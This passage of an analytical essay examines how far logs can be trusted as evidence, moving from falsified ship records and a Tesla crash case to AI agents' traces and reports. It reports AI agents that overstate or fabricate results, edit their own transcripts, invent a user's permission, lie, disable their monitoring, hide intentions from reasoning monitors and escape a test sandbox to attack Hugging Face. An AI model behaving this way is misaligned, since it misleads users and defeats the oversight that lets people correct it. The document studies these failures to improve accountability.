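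The case of the *Longshore*, a cargo ship, shows how prosecutors use the charge. The Justice Department's *Vessel operator and chief engineer convicted oily bilge water discharge offense* explains that in late 2021 the chief engineer twice ordered crew members to bypass the cleaning equipment with a portable pump and hose. He and the ship's operator admitted the dumping, but the felony they both pleaded guilty to was failing to keep an accurate oil record book.

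The engineer also made the machine's records misleading. According to IMPO's *Vessel operator, chief engineer convicted for ocean discharge*, he put as much clean seawater into the holding tank as he had removed oily water, then ran the seawater through the cleaning equipment. The electronic records covered about 9,600 gallons of it. The machine had processed that much water, but it was seawater instead of the oily water. An expert could therefore truthfully have certified that the machine was working and that nobody had altered its data.

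Investigators therefore need evidence from outside the book, and it often comes from the crew. When examiners inspected a tanker called the *Zao Galaxy*, a crew member passed one of them a note asking to meet afterwards about a "magic pipe", a common name for a pipe that bypasses the cleaning equipment. gCaptain's *V.Ships Norway Fined $2 Million for Illegal Oil Discharges from Tanker* reports that the company, Unix, eventually admitted that a ship's officer had directed crew members to discharge oily water through drums, flexible pipes and flanges. Unix paid a fine of $1.65 million.

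American courts can award up to half of such a fine to the person who reported the offence. This gives poorly paid sailors a good reason to report offences, but it also tempts an occasional liar to invent one. Physical evidence helps to distinguish true reports from false ones, because installing a pipe is harder than making up a story about one. Crews also know that physical evidence matters. According to the Justice Department's *Oil tanker engineers plead guilty charges concealing vessel pollution*, the chief engineer of the *Kriti Ruby*, an oil tanker, admitted that he had falsified the book and told crew members to hide the equipment before the Coast Guard came aboard.

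Timing can also expose a false record, if someone can testify to it. The captain of the *Galissas* had his chief officer create a logbook of oxygen levels in the cargo tanks, where too much oxygen can allow an explosion. The entries covered most of an Atlantic crossing, but the Justice Department's *Vessel operator, captain and chief engineer convicted environmental crimes* says that the crew took no readings during the voyage. A reader would have seen a plausible series of measurements, apparently made day by day, though anyone who had worked on deck might have known that nobody took them.

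These cases can't show how often crews falsify their books, because press releases cover only the forgeries that were caught. Still, the requirement to keep a book probably deters some dumping, because a crew that dumps oil can't just say nothing. Somebody has to sign an account that several shipmates know is false, and any of them could pass a note to an inspector.

### Benavides v. Tesla

When a car records its own crash, there is no crew to check the record. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that can steer and control the car's speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

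McGee could testify about his phone but not about what Autopilot had detected. The car's computer had that information, and shortly after the crash it sent a file to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. When Benavides's family and Angulo sued, Tesla told them it didn't have the data. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered the deleted data from the car's computer, along with signs that Tesla had received it.

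Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the evidence was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. That could be true, since large companies do lose track of files, but a company that had hidden the data would probably say the same thing.

The data didn't settle who was to blame either. The plaintiffs used it to argue that Autopilot had detected what was ahead and should have done more. Tesla blamed McGee, who had admitted responsibility, and argued that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. Both sides had some support, and in August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

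Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) announced a brief asking the court to vacate the verdict. Andrews and DeSanto (2026) supported Tesla the same day in *Brief of Washington Legal Foundation as Amicus Curiae Supporting Defendant-Appellant and Reversal*. The Chamber objects to the size of the punitive damages and to a duty to install safety features that aren't standard in the industry. A win for Tesla on those grounds wouldn't show that anything was wrong with the recovered data.

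The plaintiffs were lucky that the computer survived the crash and that somebody had kept it. If the only copy of the data had been on Tesla's servers, they would have had to take the company's word that there was nothing to find. The same problem can arise with AI agents, whose logs are often stored only on their developers' servers.

### Which question did each case turn on?

Of the five questions to ask of a record, the main one in the Horizon case was who held it. Fujitsu's power to change branch accounts made matters worse, but the managers most urgently needed to see the fault records. The same question was central to *Benavides*, but the plaintiffs there could access a second copy, while Misra had no second copy of Horizon's fault logs to examine.

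In the trucking study, it mattered who chose what to record, because regulators chose hours and the danger partly moved to speed. In the case of the driver who was supposedly in Arizona, it mattered who could change the log. For the oil record books, it mattered who wrote them, and for the *Galissas* logbook, it also mattered when the entries were written.

Institutional logs are still usually better evidence than diaries about the people they describe, as long as those people don't supply the entries. The cabinet's log, for example, is useful evidence for the nurse. But when the institution is a party to the dispute, its log deserves much the same suspicion as a suspect's diary, and perhaps more, because it looks neutral.

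The five questions are all about control and don't cover whether the system works. If an independent body had held a copy of Horizon's records that nobody could alter, that copy would have shown the same £24,000 shortfall for the manager in Dalmellington.

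## What records do AI agents keep of their own actions?

An AI agent usually returns its finished work with a short written account of it. Checking that account by hand can take more time than the agent saved, so several companies now have their agents supply evidence too. Some agents link to the relevant part of the trace, and others return artifacts such as screenshots and videos.

### Codex's citations

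OpenAI released Codex, a coding agent that runs in the cloud, in May 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) explains that the company trained the agent to cite terminal logs, which record its commands and their output. Each citation links to a command or a file the agent changed. Users also get a full log of the agent's actions and a diff, which shows the code before and after. OpenAI had good reason to provide these records, since in early testing the agent often claimed to have finished impossible tasks.

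Suppose a user asks Codex to fix an online shop's checkout page, and the agent reports that every test passes. (A test is a short program that checks whether the code does what it should.) The agent cites the test command and its output, "10 passed". This output is much better evidence than the agent's statement because the testing software produced it. But the agent chose what to cite. If it had deleted two failing tests from an original twelve, its report would still be true and the cited log would be genuine. The diff or the full log would show the deletion, but a user who followed only the citation would miss it.

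Elahi's bank data similarly showed the FBI where to look. Codex users have better evidence than visitors to his website, because the link leads to the log itself, not a copy the agent typed out. They still have to trust OpenAI, which runs the service, to provide a complete log.

Codex also has a command-line version that runs on the user's computer. According to the AI Agent Index's *Codex* entry, this version normally shows summaries of the agent's reasoning and actions, and users can switch to a transcript mode for more detail.

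### Cursor's videos

Cursor, which makes a code editor, gives each of its cloud agents a virtual machine, or simulated computer. The agent can use it to run the software it has written, and can return videos, screenshots and logs with the code. Nelle and Robbins, in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, describe asking an agent to change a label so it reads "No linter errors" for a clean file and "Found N errors" for a faulty one. The agent recorded itself testing the label on a clean file and on one with several errors.

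The video is good evidence that the label worked on the files shown, but neither test could reveal whether a file with a single error gets the label "Found 1 errors". An agent that overlooked that case when writing the code may well overlook it again when choosing what to film.

Another agent added links to a page in Cursor's plugin marketplace and recorded itself clicking them. A feature flag, a switch that hides unfinished features, blocked access to the page, so the agent bypassed the flag for the test and restored it before submitting the code. It also merged its work with other people's latest changes and combined everything into a single saved change. These steps are routine in programming, but they meant that the software in the video differed slightly from the software the agent submitted. Someone who reads only the final change probably won't see the bypass and would need the trace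 to find it.

Nelle and Robbins also had an agent spend 45 minutes checking Cursor's documentation website. The agent returned a recording and a summary of the features it had tested. A user who doesn't have time to watch the recording again has to rely on the agent's account.

### Showboat

Simon Willison wanted agents to demonstrate their work with fewer opportunities to cheat. His tool Showboat, which Willison (2026), in *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built*, released in February, takes over the job of writing down what a command printed. An agent uses it like this:

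1. The agent tells Showboat to start a document with a given title, and Showboat adds the time.
2. The agent supplies a note explaining what it is about to show.
3. The agent gives Showboat a command. Showboat runs the command and writes both the command and its output into the document.
4. For a picture, the agent gives Showboat a command that produces an image file, and Showboat copies the image into the document's folder and links to it.

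The agent repeats the last three steps as needed. In Willison's example, the command fetches a software project's description from the website GitHub, and Showboat writes the result underneath. The notes are the agent's account, while the commands produce the outputs.

That difference depends on the agent not editing the file directly. A Showboat document is plain text, and Willison has seen agents edit it themselves instead of using the tool. If a test command printed "2 failed", an agent could replace that with "12 passed". The "output" would then be part of the agent's account but still look like an artifact. A reader who has only the document can't tell whether an agent has edited it, so even unedited documents are less convincing.

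An agent can also mislead a reader without typing any false output. Showboat has a command for removing the latest section if something goes wrong. An agent could run a test that fails, remove that section and try again until a test passes, so that the document shows real output but none of the failures.

Showboat's "verify" command reruns all the commands and checks whether anything has changed. It would catch the false "12 passed" if the two tests still failed. But Willison isn't entirely convinced by its design. It can't detect that the agent removed a section, and it would raise a false alarm over any command that prints the time. It would also be little use for checking the agent that deleted 43 files, because it can't delete those files again.

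Keeping the document where only Showboat can write to it would protect it better. The agent could still choose poor commands, but it couldn't change their recorded output.

### Who can change the log?

The same problem affects the trace. Three products give the user and the agent different amounts of control over it:

| | Claude Code | Codex command-line version | Claude Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
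| Where is the transcript? | The user's home folder | The user's home folder | Anthropic's servers |
| Who can delete it? | The user | The user | The customer |
| Can the agent change it? | Yes, unless a sandbox or permission rule stops it | Usually not with the normal sandbox on | Probably not |

Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, writes everything that passes through a tool, including file contents and command output, to unencrypted text files. Only the operating system's file permissions protect these files. The agent normally runs commands with the user's permissions, so it can usually edit any file the user can. Some of the agents in the *Ring-0 by Default* tests edited their own transcripts.

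Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, which Willison (2025) called "nasty". He recommended setting the limit to 99,999 days, or about 274 years. Under the default, a user who notices missing files six weeks after they disappeared will find that the transcript is gone too. Users can also stop Claude Code from writing transcripts, or delete a project's transcripts with one command.

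Codex's command-line version saves a file for each session in dated folders. Vaughan (2026) notes in *Codex CLI Rollout Files* that a user can turn this off for a session. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, a sandbox typically restricts the agent to the folder it is working in. The session files are normally stored elsewhere, so the agent shouldn't be able to change them unless the user widens the sandbox or turns it off.

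A second copy would help if someone altered the file. Codex can send a record of each run to an outside collector, though OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* page lists this feature as off by default. The record includes whether each tool request was approved and whether the approval came from the user or a setting. It normally leaves out the text of the user's messages but keeps their length. If someone later forged a message in the local transcript giving the agent permission to delete three more files, the collector would have no matching entry. A settings file inside the project can't redirect the export, so an agent that can edit only the project's files can't switch it off that way.

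Anthropic keeps some copies. As of November 2026, its *API and data retention* page lists a default retention period of six years for transcripts of local sessions that organisations can access through its Compliance API, a service for retrieving records. The company also requires 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for its newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2. The harness resends the conversation on every turn, so those prompts should contain most of the agent's tool requests and their results. Comparing them with the local file could reveal later changes to the file. But in a dispute over whether Claude had caused the damage, Anthropic would be an interested party, as Tesla was when it held McGee's crash data.

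Open-source assistants can be easier to attack. Pirch and colleagues tried to alter the logs of four such agents by sending the agents messages, with up to three attempts each. They succeeded with OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, but not with Nanobot. IronClaw is a security-focused version of OpenClaw, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox, so neither precaution protected the log. Nanobot's log may have survived because the researchers had turned on its sandbox, which is off by default.

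The researchers used a monitor in the operating system's kernel, rather than the agents' logs, to find out what the agents had done. It recorded events such as file changes as they happened, in case an agent later undid them. Even this independent record could have had gaps if the monitor had watched only the agent's main program, so the researchers extended it to follow other programs that the agent started.

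### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, but probably not a coding agent fixing a website. The blog post *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026) lists what the logs must cover, including risks, modifications to the system and how it is operating. Companies must keep the logs for at least six months.

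These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* reports.

Ben, who writes for the software vendor Grepture, points out that organisations using high-risk systems will have to keep the logs themselves. The Act doesn't require an outside party to hold them. So if a rejected applicant claimed that an employer's screening software had discriminated against them, the employer would hold much of the evidence. Automatic recording should still help the applicant, because the employer couldn't wait for a complaint before deciding what to record.

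### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), is non-binding guidance from researchers, companies and government bodies. Its auditability principle goes further than Article 12 because it covers tampering. It also asks developers to give ordinary users a way to inspect what an agent did for them. But it leaves the log with the companies involved instead of an outside holder. Its requirement that "authorised parties" be able to verify an agent's actions may not help a stranger the agent has harmed, because the stranger would first need authorisation.

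Bengio and colleagues cite Google's approach as an example. Google's framework for secure agents calls for similar logs and warns that attackers may target them because they can contain sensitive information. This risk is a reason to limit who can read a log, but too strict a limit could keep it from someone who needs it as evidence.

### Drafts at the IETF

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for AI agents' logs. Sharif submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards and lets anyone submit a draft. The IETF's page for the first version, from March, lists it as an individual draft, so it isn't a standard and doesn't have the IETF's endorsement. The August revision still gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the EU's logging rules take effect, although the EU had already postponed them.

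The draft would let agents with little or no verified identity write their own records. It recommends that they declare this, and acknowledges that such records are weaker evidence because the agent could leave something out. For agents with stronger identity checks, it recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway that the agent's requests pass through, write the records. This is only a recommendation, so these agents could also write their own records and still follow the format.

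The draft is stricter about timing. Systems that EU law classes as high-risk must record a log entry before the agent changes anything outside itself, and should record another afterwards. If an agent crashed while deleting files, the log would still show the decision to allow the deletion.

But the draft also forbids storing raw inputs and outputs in the log, to protect privacy. The log contains a digital fingerprint of each tool request instead. In the case of the 43 deleted files, a reader would see that the agent had used a deletion tool but wouldn't see the overly broad command. If the company had kept a copy of the command in a separate system, the fingerprint could show whether it matched the one the agent sent. Without that copy, the fingerprint would be little help in explaining what went wrong.

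Sharif's draft links each entry to the one before it so that later changes are easier to detect. It also recommends, but doesn't require, storing a fingerprint of the whole session separately, for example with a timestamping service, so that an outsider could check the log.

Another draft on the IETF's site, *AGTP-LOG* (2026), would have the log's operator sign every entry with a key that the agent doesn't control. This should stop an agent from forging its own record. But if one company runs both the agent and the log, it could still sign a false entry. Sharif's gateway has the same weakness. He argues that an independent component has no incentive to alter the record, but the company that owns the component might have one if its agent deletes a customer's files.

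## Do AI agents' accounts match what they did?

An agent's report is often all a user reads before accepting the work. Most reports seem to be accurate, but a large minority contain something false. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents. One researcher compared each report with the earlier messages and tool records, and another checked the result. They called a claim unfaithful only if it contradicted the records or clearly went beyond them. By this standard, 162 reports (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

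The false claims more often overstated results than described work that never happened. The researchers separately sorted 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and 10% misreported what the agent had done or what a check had found. The sample includes only problems that users noticed, so the mix may be different among those they missed.

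One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to the wrong copy of the project, so the developer's request to merge the changes still showed conflicts. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had run on the previous version. Both agents could have cited genuine log lines, as Codex does, and their reports would have looked well supported.

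Users needed a median of three more messages to resolve a problem like this, and the agent needed a little under six minutes. The developers in SWE-chat volunteered to share logs from public projects, so the 37% figure may not hold inside companies.

Software can do much of the checking if it has the trace. Yang and colleagues built a detector from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a list of common reporting errors. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when the researchers only asked it to find unfaithful claims. The detector once flagged a claim that an installation had created a file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The researchers had accepted the claim because that installation normally creates the file.

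### How many false reports are serious?

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found a much lower rate of serious cases, with severe "overselling" in only 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions it studied. Overselling means that an agent's messages would give a reasonable user too favorable an impression of the work. Claude Opus 5 judged 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and the researchers' own coding work. It rated a case severe if the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live, or if the agent's conduct was blatant, such as inventing a test result.

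The difference between 37% and 1.8% probably comes mostly from the threshold. Yang and colleagues' cases include an agent that created four to-do files and reported 14 in total when there were 10, a false claim that would hardly count as severe.

Agents also seem to run ordinary tests when they should. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps where the author could read their tool calls. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 combinations of model and harness small programming jobs, each with a shortcut that looked like a finished job. In 12 runs each, most combinations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. Twelve runs can't rule out occasional false reports, though, because an agent that made one in every five runs would still have about a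 7% chance of making none in 12.

The same tests showed a bigger problem when the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. In all six of its replies, Codex went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction, which Claude Code never did. If a user asks an agent like Codex to confirm that nothing else was deleted, it may say yes even when that is false.

Agents did worse on a harder job in *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents had to build or modify other agents. Of 33 modified agents, 13 made at least one claim that the logs or output files contradicted. Some of the builders' own reports were wrong too, often because the builders said their code worked without having run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required reports, but the final file differed from every version it had run. This can easily happen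 when an agent tests its work, makes one last change and then reports the earlier result.

Missing information is another common cause of inaccurate accounts. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that weren't asked to deceive anyone but made up the contents of files or web pages they couldn't open, then answered confidently without mentioning the problem.

### What do the companies report?

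OpenAI and Anthropic both say their newer models report their own actions more accurately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test for false reports in coding, including false claims about actions, checks and work still running. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made such reports about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, which required a search tool that wasn't available, Sol failed to mention the missing tool about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions its products use to discourage it, so neither model's rate would apply to everyday use.

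Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that the model makes false claims of task completion less often than earlier models. A Digital Applied (2026) blog post about the card for the previous version, Claude Fable 5, reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

These improvements look real, but the 4.6% and the 37% measure different things, because an honest summary can still contain a claim that the trace doesn't support.

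### Mistake, overclaim or lie?

Suppose the agent that deleted 43 files had written, "I deleted only files more than two years old." The statement is a mistake if the agent was working from a list that gave the wrong dates. It is an overclaim if the agent never checked which files the command would remove, because it stated as fact something it didn't know. It is a lie if the agent had noticed that three newer files were missing and left them out of the report. The wording is the same in each case, so a reader needs the trace to find out what information the agent had when it wrote the sentence.

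*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* instructs the judge not to call a case severe on the ground of blatant conduct when an agent misreads a confusing test result, because the report had a real source. This exception doesn't cover an agent that reports a result with no source.

One agent in that study had to interview a user about a planned product and record the answers. Its question tool was broken and returned a blank all sixteen times. Each time, the agent named in its reasoning a choice the user had supposedly made, and it saved these choices in a file for other agents to follow. The user later asked where the answers had come from. The agent had invented them, but its reasoning contains no sign that it knew this at the time. An agent can therefore fabricate answers without lying, although this leaves the user no better off.

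The best evidence that an agent lied is a passage in which it recognises that its statement is false. *Trilemma* (2026) put agents in a simulated workplace, each acting for one employee. Alice's agent told her colleagues that she had never done a staged rollout, in which a company releases software to a few users at a time. Alice had done two. In its next step, the agent wrote, "I've now posted a false statement to the channel." It considered correcting the statement publicly but decided that the lie protected Alice and harmed nobody else. It then told Alice the truth, while another employee's agent passed on the false claim.

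The news site Forkast reports something similar about GPT-5.6 Sol. In its summaries for users, the model often played down or left out strategies that it had called cheating in its written reasoning. An investigator who has both texts has good evidence that the omission wasn't a mistake.

A false claim about the user can be the most damaging kind, because it shifts blame to the user. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1 was trying to free up computing power by deleting another job, which required the user's explicit approval. The model supplied a quotation beginning "Bypass limit for deletes please," which the user had never written. Anthropic's monitoring found such ways around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's completions, but they are a good reason to check the user's original message whenever an agent says it had permission.

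Even when a report is provably false, the motive may be unclear. *Why do models task game* examines whether models that appear to finish tasks without really doing so are following a crude habit or honestly trying to do what the user wants and getting it wrong. The company running the agent may also have asked for the falsehood. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false more often than its other recent models did, if it judged the harm to be low.

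A well-known incident shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agent's account is true. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. The agent admitted this and said it had panicked. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. That may have been a lie, or the agent may not have checked the backups. The panic is even harder to confirm, because a trace can show what commands an agent ran but not whether it panicked.

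In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that an OpenAI agent had weakened the monitoring of its own work and then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

### Paying a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to get more honest accounts from models by changing how it rewards those accounts in training. Usually, a model's answer gets a single score that combines correctness, helpfulness and other qualities, so the model can raise its score by making bad work look good.

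OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report, called a "confession", after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one and mentions any doubts. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats keeps any reward it gained by cheating and gets more reward for admitting it.

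In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the count was right, which could fool a weak grader. It then admitted in its confession that it had missed the counts. OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. With training, the model got better at fooling the grader about the answers, but it also came to confess nearly every time it failed.

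Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why the model might cheat on a task but admit it in the confession. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance. The trick then has the higher expected reward. In the confession, a lie might also fool the grader half the time, but the truth is easy to tell and check because the model can point to the trick. If the grader accepts honest admissions more than half the time, honesty has the higher expected reward.

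Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of answers. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all answers, including those that followed instructions. If half the answers broke instructions, the model would have failed to confess in about 9% of those, which is still a low rate.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say so outright instead of saying it wasn't sure. One test gave the model a reason to fail on purpose by telling it that a score above 50% would stop its release. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers without saying it had done so to stay under the limit.

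OpenAI found that most failures to confess came from real confusion. The agent that deleted 43 files would probably not have confessed either, because nothing in its conversation showed that anything had gone wrong. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may honestly answer the questions people ask and never mention a problem nobody thought to ask about.

A critic in the discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* accepts that admissions are easy to verify but doubts that the method will keep working for long. Checking a model's claim that its work is fine is as hard as checking the work itself, and a capable model could learn which false reassurances get past the grader. This seems right, so a confession that reports no problems is much weaker evidence than an admission, as with Nora's diary in an American court.

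OpenAI calls the confession method a proof of concept and tested it on a small scale. Confessions also come after the event, so with one, a user might have learned about a deleted database sooner, but it wouldn't have prevented the deletion.

### Confessing to things that never happened

A model's admission of a fault is weak evidence if models without the fault often admit to it too. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked three models about faults that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations and promoting themselves. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to four of these faults in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models did so in at most one answer out of 40 (2.5%). Some of Llama's admissions may have been partly true, since ordinary language models do sometimes invent citations. But the models differed widely, so the value of an admission depends on which model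 made it.

The details of a confession can be false too. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) studied models in which researchers had planted a hidden fault, and used other models to expose it. For comparison, the researchers included a model that had learned from one with no planted fault. This comparison model still confessed to sinister-sounding goals, such as collecting as much data as possible. The wording of the question had largely determined these details.

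Suppose a company's agent does 2,000 jobs and deletes something it shouldn't have in 40 of them. The company asks about this after every job, and the agent reports 36 of the 40 improper deletions. The table shows what happens if it also falsely reports an improper deletion after some of the other 1,960 jobs, at rates similar to those of Llama and Qwen.

| Clean jobs that end in a confession | False confessions | True confessions | Chance that a confession is true |
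|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 392 | 36 | 8% |
| 2.5% | 49 | 36 | 42% |

Most of the confessions are false in both cases, because clean jobs far outnumber faulty ones. The real rates for questions about particular jobs could be very different, and there is some reason to think they are better. Barak and colleagues found that when their model hadn't misbehaved, it usually said so or didn't bring the subject up, even before the extra training.

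The company can make the confessions more useful by asking open questions. An agent asked "What did you delete?" has to supply the details itself, whereas "Did you delete the invoices?" suggests an answer. If the agent names a file and a command, somebody can look for the command in the trace and the file on the disk instead of having to trust the confession.

### What written reasoning leaves out

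Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text looks like a record of why the agent did something. When it contains an admission, as it did for Alice's agent, it can be the best evidence available. But a model can also act for reasons it never writes down.

Researchers can sometimes detect these reasons by examining a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing text. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, this method regularly revealed signs of rule-breaking and concealment during bad behaviour, even when the written reasoning contained no hint of them. Anthropic reports related findings for Mythos 5.1, including "knowing fabrication". Such signs are harder to interpret than a written sentence, and ordinary users cannot look for them.

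Experiments can also test whether a model's written reasoning has any connection to its answer, as *RFEval* (2026) does by altering the reasoning. In one item, a law question about when a court must exclude a confession, the altered reasoning misstates the rule. The model, Magistral Small, then writes that the rule is wrong and answers the question. The benchmark counts this as faithful because a reader can see where the model departed from the earlier reasoning. If the model had given the same answer without mentioning the error, its written reasoning would have supported a different answer.

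Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative to investigators. In 2025, OpenAI published a paper on models that cheated on real programming tasks. According to thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, reading the models' reasoning caught far more of the cheating than watching their actions alone. But when the models were trained hard enough on what their reasoning said, they learned to keep their intentions out of it and went on cheating. The title refers to this kind of training.

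The problem has since become more pressing. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to hide, so it shows more about what Astra can do than about what it normally does. Anthropic likewise found that Mythos 5.1 was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning than nearly all of the company's earlier models.

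A model's written reasoning is stronger evidence when it incriminates the model than when it looks innocent, just as a confession is stronger evidence than a denial. Innocent-looking reasoning becomes even weaker evidence as models get better at controlling what they write.

Barak and colleagues hope that confessions will remain useful if written reasoning becomes harder to read. In OpenAI's tests, models confessed accurately even when they had written no reasoning. When confessing, a model can also draw on its internal activity from the original task, which an outside reader of the trace can't see. But in several early comparisons, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the reasoning.

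### Writing for an examiner

A model that suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave better than usual. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor its work, which OpenAI calls "metagaming". Forkast reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw signs that GPT-5.6 Sol was anticipating how people might monitor it. The news site Transformer raised the concern that Astra, which often recognised evaluations, might be pretending to behave well to pass them.

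A model doesn't always write down its suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos 5.1 was aware of being tested when it hadn't said so. *Section 4a* describes occasional cases in which Mythos Preview internally considered how a grader would score its work, including ways to obscure what it had done, and wrote none of this down.

A low rate of false reports in a company's tests could therefore mean that the model is honest, or that it reports honestly when it expects somebody to check. OpenAI acknowledges this and says readers should weigh its results alongside the evidence of test awareness. Studies of real sessions largely avoid this problem because nobody set those sessions up as tests. The SWE-chat figures are especially useful for this reason, though an agent in those sessions could still often expect the developer to try the code.

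An agent's reports may be safest to rely on when they cover work that the user was obviously going to check. A user will notice a false claim that a web page loads as soon as they visit it, but an agent's claim that it searched 400 old contracts and found nothing unusual could go unchallenged for years. Asking the agent whether it was sure would tell the user little.

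## Whom has an AI agent's record cleared or incriminated?

Investigators sometimes have to work out what an agent did without knowing whose agent it was. In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, stated that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. The company didn't know which model powered the agent, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

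The agent turned out to be OpenAI's. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and the models got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, apparently looking for help with the test.

### Two sets of logs

On the way, the agent had taken over a computer outside both companies and used it as a base. Hugging Face's staff recovered some of the agent's logs from that machine while stopping the intrusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Investigators reconstructed these actions by matching the agent's logs with Hugging Face's own platform logs.

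Each set of logs was weaker evidence alone than the two were together. The agent had full control of the outside machine, so its logs there were entirely self-kept. In Hugging Face's logs, an intruder with a stolen password looks just like the password's owner.

Suppose the agent's log contains a command to copy a file at 14:05:10, and the platform log shows somebody copying that file a second later. The platform log confirms that the command worked, and the agent's log shows where it came from. One match might be a coincidence, but hundreds in the same order couldn't be. A command with no matching request in the platform log may have failed, while a request with no matching command suggests that part of the agent's log is missing or there was a second intruder.

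Hugging Face was therefore an independent party whose own record of the events matched the agent's log. But it was also the victim, and by the end it held both sets of logs, so everyone else still had to trust its reconstruction of the events.

The reconstruction also had gaps. Hugging Face recovered only some of the agent's logs and decoded most of the encrypted material, so the agent probably did more than the 17,600 actions show. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that finding no bulk copying in the logs under review doesn't prove that nothing left the company. Hugging Face first described five customer datasets that the agent had opened as answers to the test, but later corrected this to say only that their names and files suggested a connection.

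There were also so many actions that a person spending 30 seconds on each would need about 18 working days to read them all once. Hugging Face used AI and finished in hours. It first tried commercial models, but this required sending them large amounts of real attack code, and their safeguards didn't distinguish investigators from attackers. So it ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials outside the company.

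The model helped decode material the agent had disguised. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the passwords and other secrets that investigators recovered after decoding. Elahi hoped to hide by posting more pictures than anyone could look through, but that works much less well when a model can read everything.

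### What OpenAI's records added

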